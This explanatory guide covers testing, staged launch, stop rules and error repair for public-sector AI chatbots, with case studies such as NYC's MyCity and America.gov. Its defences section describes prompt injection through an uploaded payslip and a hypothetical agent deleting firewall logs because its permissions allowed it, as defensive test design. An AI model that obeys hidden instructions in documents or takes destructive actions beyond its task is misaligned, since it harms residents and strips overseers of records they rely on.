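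The county wants its chatbot to submit forms, as the US government plans for America.gov from 2027. This would help because some residents abandon long forms. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Australian government expects agentic AI could make busy public services quicker and more consistent.

Security agencies are more cautious. In Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries recommend using AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An application for food benefits is neither. The county can stay closer to that advice by letting the model prepare a draft and having ordinary software submit it when the resident presses a button. The review should still treat this as a new system and expect these defences:

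| Defence | While the chatbot answers questions | When it prepares applications |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | None | Before it opens a saved draft or a case record |
| Permissions | Reads approved documents | Edits one draft, for the person logged in |
| Confirmation | None | The resident checks the completed form and submits it |
| Undo | Staff correct the source document | The resident can correct the application and keep its original date |
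| Record | Question, answer, passages and model version | Every change to the form, and who or what made it |

Ordinary software should check identity, because hostile text might cause a model to treat a user as already verified. A date of birth and a Social Security number are not enough, since a former husband may know both. Residents who can't pass an online check, perhaps because they share a phone, need a way to prove who they are in person.

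The chatbot should never have unrestricted access to the case system. The six agencies describe a hypothetical customer-service agent that received broad access when it started and kept relying on that approval. An attacker who had taken over one of its components could then reach billing and refunds. The county's software should check the resident's permission on every request. This check would also have prevented the McHire fault. When the model reads an uploaded payslip, it should have no access to other tools, in case the payslip contains instructions. Staff should continue to handle changes to bank details.

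Asking residents to confirm their applications catches only some mistakes. Suppose the chatbot prepares 1,000 applications a month and enters a wrong income, address or household member in 3% of them. If half of the affected residents notice, 15 applications a month are still submitted with errors. SNAP applicants sign under penalty of perjury, so a figure the model misread becomes the resident's own false statement. The confirmation page should show the actual form, not the model's summary, and ask people to confirm their income and household separately. Caseworkers should also be able to see which entries came from the model before they accuse anyone of lying.

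An undo button could cost a new SNAP applicant money if it makes her withdraw a faulty form and start again, because SNAP generally counts a new applicant's benefits from the day of application.

The record must be stored where the chatbot can't alter it. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The county's testers should try the equivalent by uploading a payslip with a hidden instruction to change the applicant's address. They should then check that the address stays the same, that the attempt appears in the record and that a staff member notices it.

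## Deciding to launch, releasing in stages and stopping

The invented county's reviewers now have test results, a user study, a staffing plan and a list of unfixed problems. They can approve the launch, approve it with conditions, narrow the chatbot's scope or refuse. Before the tests began, the county should have settled which results would lead to which decision.

### Setting limits before the results arrive

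Each limit needs a number, a way to measure it and a consequence. All the limits and results in this table are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in a random sample | Rule out a rate above 1% | 1 in 500 answers | Passes |
| Severe errors on the danger list | None | 2, both about appeal deadlines | Appeals leave the scope |
| Gap between fluent English speakers and others in taking the right next step | Rule out a gap above 10 points | 4 points, but possibly 11 | Launch only with a telephone interpreter on offer, and a larger study within six months |
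| Hand-overs during opening hours | 95% reach a caseworker within 15 minutes | 97% | Passes |
| Emergency messages | Fixed safety text every time | 60 of 60 | Passes |

The chatbot should have to pass every limit separately, with no overall score. Even if it also answers 94% of ordinary questions accurately, that should not outweigh two errors about appeals, because the good answers and the errors go to different people.

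An average can also hide a failure within a single measure. If 190 residents wait one minute for a caseworker and 10 wait an hour, the average wait is about four minutes. The county therefore limits the share of residents who wait too long.

The limit on group differences is stricter than it looks because it accounts for uncertainty in the measured gap. With 366 people in each language group, a measured gap of 4 points is compatible with a true gap of 11 points. If the limit applied only to the measured gap, the county could pass more easily by running a smaller, less reliable study.

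Strict limits harm some residents, who would do better with an imperfect chatbot than with a busy telephone line. Narrowing the chatbot's scope often reduces that harm. If appeals make up 2% of the 60,000 monthly conversations, excluding them affects 1,200 and lets the other 58,800 go ahead. But the county then has to test that the chatbot passes disputes to a caseworker, even when the resident doesn't use the word "appeal".

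The county should refuse to launch the chatbot when it can't isolate the problem, for example when severe errors appear across many topics with no common cause, or when it can't staff hand-overs even for a small scope. It should also refuse if the supplier won't provide logs, because it couldn't investigate a mistake after launch without them.

Conditions are useful only if somebody has to meet them, so each one needs a named person, a date and a consequence, such as closing the chatbot to new users if the larger language study is late. If the chatbot narrowly misses a limit, the reviewers shouldn't change the limit just so that it passes. If they have another good reason to change it, the county should test again with new questions.

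### MyCity, 2023–2026

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. A note on the page warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

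At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had "garnered trust". Kim mentioned the Air Canada case and said that a government could not risk losing trust like that "even one time". Rakesh Malhotra, whose company had worked on the chatbot, recalled that Kim's team always asked how to "get to yes". Malhotra said the team discussed concerns, but not to slow things down.

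On 29 March, The Markup, which investigates technology, and the local newsroom The City published the results of their own tests. The chatbot had told them that businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It had also said that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal there except in rare circumstances, and had failed to give the correct minimum wage.

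The city kept the chatbot online. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that the Associated Press tried it five days after the investigation appeared and got more bad answers. The chatbot suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said that a restaurant could still serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

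The city also strengthened its warnings, telling people on the page to check answers against the links and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Its answers had also become inconsistent. A tenant lawyer had asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot had answered no. The Markup asked twice in the same words and got two very different answers.

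The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. Users also had to accept its limitations before starting. Even so, Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Eric Adams as mayor, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it was costing around half a million dollars. Building the foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the running cost is unclear.

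The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the investigation, and the chatbot's page said that the "beta test has ended". A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested removing the chatbot as a possible saving while the new mayor faced a $12 billion budget gap. The removal therefore depended on an election and a deficit, whereas a stop rule could have forced a decision in April 2024.

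### When a chatbot can learn from real use

Adams defended the decision to keep MyCity online by saying that finding faults through use "is how it's done" in technology. An adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map that made bad mistakes before it improved. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

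Adams had a point. A county that waited to find every fault before launching a chatbot would never launch it, because residents ask questions that no tester thinks of. The researchers behind the eating disorders chatbot Tessa found its worst scripted replies only by reading real conversations.

The comparison with MapQuest is weaker. A driver who follows a bad map to a dead end knows at once that the map is wrong. A café owner who takes a share of the tips on the chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong, and has little reason to complain because it brings in money. The waiter loses the money but has never seen the chatbot. The city was therefore unlikely to learn of that error through use alone, however long the chatbot ran.

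The city could have found this fault without real users. Whether an employer may take tips is an obvious question for a chatbot that advises employers, and a labour lawyer could have asked it at the start of testing. Real use is a reasonable way to find the unexpected faults that remain after the obvious tests.

Learning from a chatbot's errors after launch is defensible when the service owner reads its answers to find them, rather than waiting for a complaint or a journalist's report. The chatbot should have few users at first, and staff should be able to reach them before a wrong answer harms them. The service owner must also be willing to withdraw the chatbot. Adams promised to fix the problems but didn't say, in the remarks that The Markup and Offenhartz quoted, what would make him withdraw it.

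### GOV.UK Chat's gradual opening

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) also learned from real users, but had far more evidence before it opened GOV.UK Chat widely. Development began in 2023, and about 10,000 people took part in trials over the 18 months before the full launch, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). During development, the team replaced the chatbot's OpenAI technology with Anthropic's Claude. A pilot in the GOV.UK app followed in October 2025.

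On 9 March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament that the team had worked with Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute on safeguards and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She promised that testing would continue as the service developed. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces her answer.

GDS opened the chatbot to app users on 26 March without publicising it. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions over the next seven weeks. The team watched how people used the chatbot, checked that the safety measures worked and found that it performed at the same level as in the pilot. GDS announced the official launch on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, and they still had to opt in to use the chatbot.

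An unannounced opening is a good way to find uncommon faults without exposing everyone to them. A fault that affects one question in 5,000 would probably not appear in a pilot of 1,000 questions, but would come up about three times in 15,000, though the team would still have to notice it. The early users may also have been unusual, since people who try an unannounced feature are probably more confident with technology than the average claimant.

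GDS wrote that careful testing had given it the confidence to launch, but its announcement didn't include the limits the chatbot had to meet at each stage. An outsider can see that the team moved slowly and measured a good deal, but it is harder to tell what result would have made the team wait.

### Utah's checks on prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah and the health company Doctronic announced a pilot in which software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each one. The software therefore resembles the invented clinic's chatbot, which needed the most demanding review of the four earlier examples. The pilot excludes some riskier medicines, including opioid painkillers. For the rest, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software may act alone.

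Counting each class of medicine separately is the best feature of this design. A patient can't infer from a perfect record with allergy tablets that the software handles blood pressure medicine safely, and under this rule a good record with one can't make up for a poor record with the other.

But 250 is a small sample for a decision that can injure someone. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 in a class, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the formula used for the Alaskan probate chatbot. At that rate, 10,000 renewals a year would include 120 dangerous ones. Random checks should therefore continue after the software begins to act alone.

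Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is encouraging, but deciding how to treat a new complaint differs from deciding whether a patient should stay on a medicine they already take. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients and physicians.

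Checking early cases can also fail, because a physician who sees the software's recommendation first could accept a wrong one, as some of the Los Angeles caseworkers did. It would be safer for the physician to decide before seeing the recommendation and then compare the two.

### America.gov

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration runs it. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the site describes itself as turning 29,000 websites into one. People can use it without an account. Its chatbot answers questions about benefits, eligibility and deadlines, so many of its uses are consequential.

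Scribner describes several safeguards. The chatbot cites official pages and declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. The site encourages people to include their dates, state and circumstances, whereas GOV.UK Chat users are asked not to share personal information. More detail can make an answer more useful, but it also makes it more like personal advice. Scribner's account of the launch mentions no accuracy figures or test results.

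The America.gov chatbot changed how it answered a question about the 2020 election on the day it launched. *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements* (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026) reported that it had told the Associated Press that widespread fraud did not change the outcome, contrary to Trump's claims, but began to decline the question as political while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The next day some users got answers and others got refusals, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site.

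Whatever the cause, any results from testing the chatbot on those questions that morning would have been out of date by the afternoon. A benefits office might welcome being able to correct an answer within an hour, but a hurried correction can introduce a new error. Users and outside testers need a public record of such changes to know whether earlier tests still apply.

Outsiders began testing the site immediately. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. Gounder's article, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, appeared the day after the launch and covers both right and wrong answers. A test like this can find faults that the developers missed, but even if a chatbot answered 37 randomly sampled questions correctly, its error rate could still be nearly 8%.

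The chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Such praise encourages people to act on AI answers without checking them. Testers should also compare medical answers with independent evidence, because a chatbot that accurately repeats an official page will still be wrong if the page is wrong.

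At launch, America.gov could only provide information. The government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals on the site from 2027, such as enrolling in Medicare and applying for a passport, according to Oberoi (2026) in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that an executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. Will (2026), in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*, quoted Ed Forst, head of the General Services Administration, calling America.gov a "moonshot".

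Announcing a launch date for a feature before publishing the results it must achieve makes it harder to delay the launch if the results are poor. The administration could reduce the pressure to launch by starting with one low-risk form, publishing its error rate and adding other forms only when that rate is within a stated limit.

### Stages for the county

In an invented example, the county could open its chatbot in three stages. For the first month, 500 residents use it in the benefits office and public libraries, with staff beside them. The residents leave a telephone number, and caseworkers read every chatbot answer by the next working day and call anyone whose answer contained a serious error.

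The county then offers the chatbot to one in ten visitors to its website, chosen at random. That would produce about 6,000 conversations a month, including 2,400 about eligibility or deadlines. If 3% of those answers contained severe errors, 72 residents a month would receive one, compared with 720 at full scale.

Choosing visitors at random also gives the county a comparison group. It can check whether those offered the chatbot complete more applications, miss fewer deadlines or abandon fewer calls than the other nine in ten. If the county let people volunteer, it couldn't tell whether the chatbot had helped or whether the volunteers were already better at using websites.

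The chatbot opens to everyone only after it has met the limits for two months in a row. The county shouldn't move it to the next stage just because the project plan gives a date. The county should also be willing to go back a stage, for example by again limiting the chatbot to one visitor in ten after a change of model.

### A stop rule

Once the chatbot is open to everyone, auditors check a random sample of 400 of the 24,000 answers about eligibility or deadlines each month. If they find nine or more severe errors, the county suspends the chatbot for those topics, but the chatbot can still answer questions about opening hours.

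If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance that the rule triggers in a given month is

P = 1 − Σ C(400, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 8

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 400. The sum is the chance of finding eight errors or fewer. The table compares the rule with a stricter and a looser one.

| Suspend at | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
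|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more errors | 11% | 69% | 96% |
| 9 or more errors | 2% | 41% | 85% |
| 12 or more errors | 0.1% | 11% | 54% |

If the true rate is 1%, the highest the county accepts, a threshold of nine has about a 2% chance of wrongly suspending the chatbot in any given month, and a 22% chance of doing so at least once over 12 months. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of suspension is about 85% each month, and the chance of missing the problem two months in a row is about 2%.

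A threshold of seven would catch more bad months but would wrongly suspend the chatbot in one in nine acceptable months. Each suspension sends people back to the telephone queue, where some will give up. A threshold of 12 would miss almost half of the months with a 3% rate. A threshold of nine is a reasonable compromise, though a county whose telephone line works well could use a lower one.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every severe error. If they missed a third, a true rate of 3% would look like 2%, and the rule would trigger only 41% of the time. A second person should therefore mark some of the same answers without seeing the original marks.

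The auditors can mark 100 answers a week and suspend the chatbot as soon as they find the ninth error, rather than waiting until the end of the month. This doesn't change the probabilities in the table, but it could protect residents who would have used the chatbot in the remaining weeks.

Even a well-chosen threshold can miss a dangerous fault that affects one topic. Suppose the chatbot gives everyone aged 55 to 64 the old SNAP age limit but makes no other severe errors. That is 300 wrong answers a month, or 1.25% of the 24,000. The auditors would find five on average. They would have only about a 7% chance of finding nine or more, but a 96% chance of finding at least two. The county therefore also needs a rule to suspend a topic when auditors find two severe errors about the same point.

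Some failures should trigger a suspension the first time they happen, including showing one resident another's information and failing to display the fixed text in an emergency. In these cases, whoever is on duty should be able to switch off the chatbot without calling a meeting.

The county should publish the rule before launch. That makes it harder for officials to ignore, and a suspension looks less like a scandal if the public already knows that one may happen. During a suspension, the chatbot's page should show a telephone number, opening hours and links to the forms, and the call centre needs a plan for the extra calls. Before reopening a topic, the county should find the cause, fix it and test the chatbot with questions that the supplier hasn't seen.

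### Finding errors and repairing the harm

Random audits can take weeks to find a rare error, so the county also needs faster sources of error reports. A "This looks wrong" button under every answer would help, but only with mistakes that users notice. Caseworkers may be a better source because they meet people after an error has harmed them. They should ask anyone who has missed a deadline or been told the wrong rule where they got the information, and report any answer that came from the chatbot.

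Auditors should also read some conversations that are especially likely to contain harm, such as those in which the chatbot told someone they probably didn't qualify. They should report these results separately from the random sample.

A single credible complaint is enough to begin an investigation. Staff ask the chatbot the same question several times, look at the passages it retrieved and write a short incident report within a day. The report records the chatbot's wrong answer, the probable cause, the number of people who may have received it and the name of the person responsible for correcting it.

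Suppose a caseworker discovers that the chatbot has been giving the old SNAP age limit for two months. On the county's assumptions, up to 600 people aged 55 to 64 have received the wrong answer. Correcting the document protects people who ask later but doesn't help those who have already been misinformed.

Most of them used the chatbot without logging in, so the county can't identify them from the transcripts. But it knows the ages of people who already receive SNAP, so it could write to every recipient aged 55 to 64, explain the mistake in plain language, state the correct rule and give a number to call. Some letters would go to people who had never used the chatbot, but they are worth sending to reach the retired man before he loses three months of benefits. For people who had not yet applied, the county could put a notice on the chatbot's first screen and on posters at food banks.

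The county should then review the case of everyone in that age group whose benefits stopped during those two months. Some may have had an exemption that nobody recorded, and others may be able to regain eligibility. Caseworkers should contact them without waiting for a complaint and use whatever discretion the rules allow. A letter that only apologises and tells people to reapply would leave them to fix the county's mistake.

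The county could publish a short account of each serious incident, without personal details. Other counties with the same supplier could then check for the same fault, and residents could see whether mistakes lead to repairs.

### Retesting after a change

Changes to the law are often predictable. When Congress raised SNAP's upper age limit, a county with a chatbot could have listed the affected documents and test questions before the new rule applied. If the new answers aren't ready when the rule takes effect, the chatbot should stop answering questions about it and refer people to staff. Testers should also ask about the old rule, since people who read about it years ago will still mention it.

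A new model requires a full retest even if the supplier describes it as better. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one 920. The new model might have corrected 50 mistakes and introduced 30. If five of the new mistakes concern appeal deadlines, the change has made the chatbot more dangerous despite the higher score. The county should compare the two models question by question and read every answer that got worse.

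Smaller changes need less testing. After editing a document, staff can rerun the questions that depend on it, plus a selection of others in case the edit has changed which passages the search finds for them. A new instruction to the model can affect any answer, so staff need to rerun the whole danger list.

Suppliers sometimes make changes without announcing them. To catch these, the county can ask the chatbot the same 50 questions every night and alert staff when an answer changes in substance. Fifty questions are too few to measure the error rate, but they could reveal an unannounced change. Staff would then have to find out what the supplier changed before deciding whether the chatbot should open in the morning.
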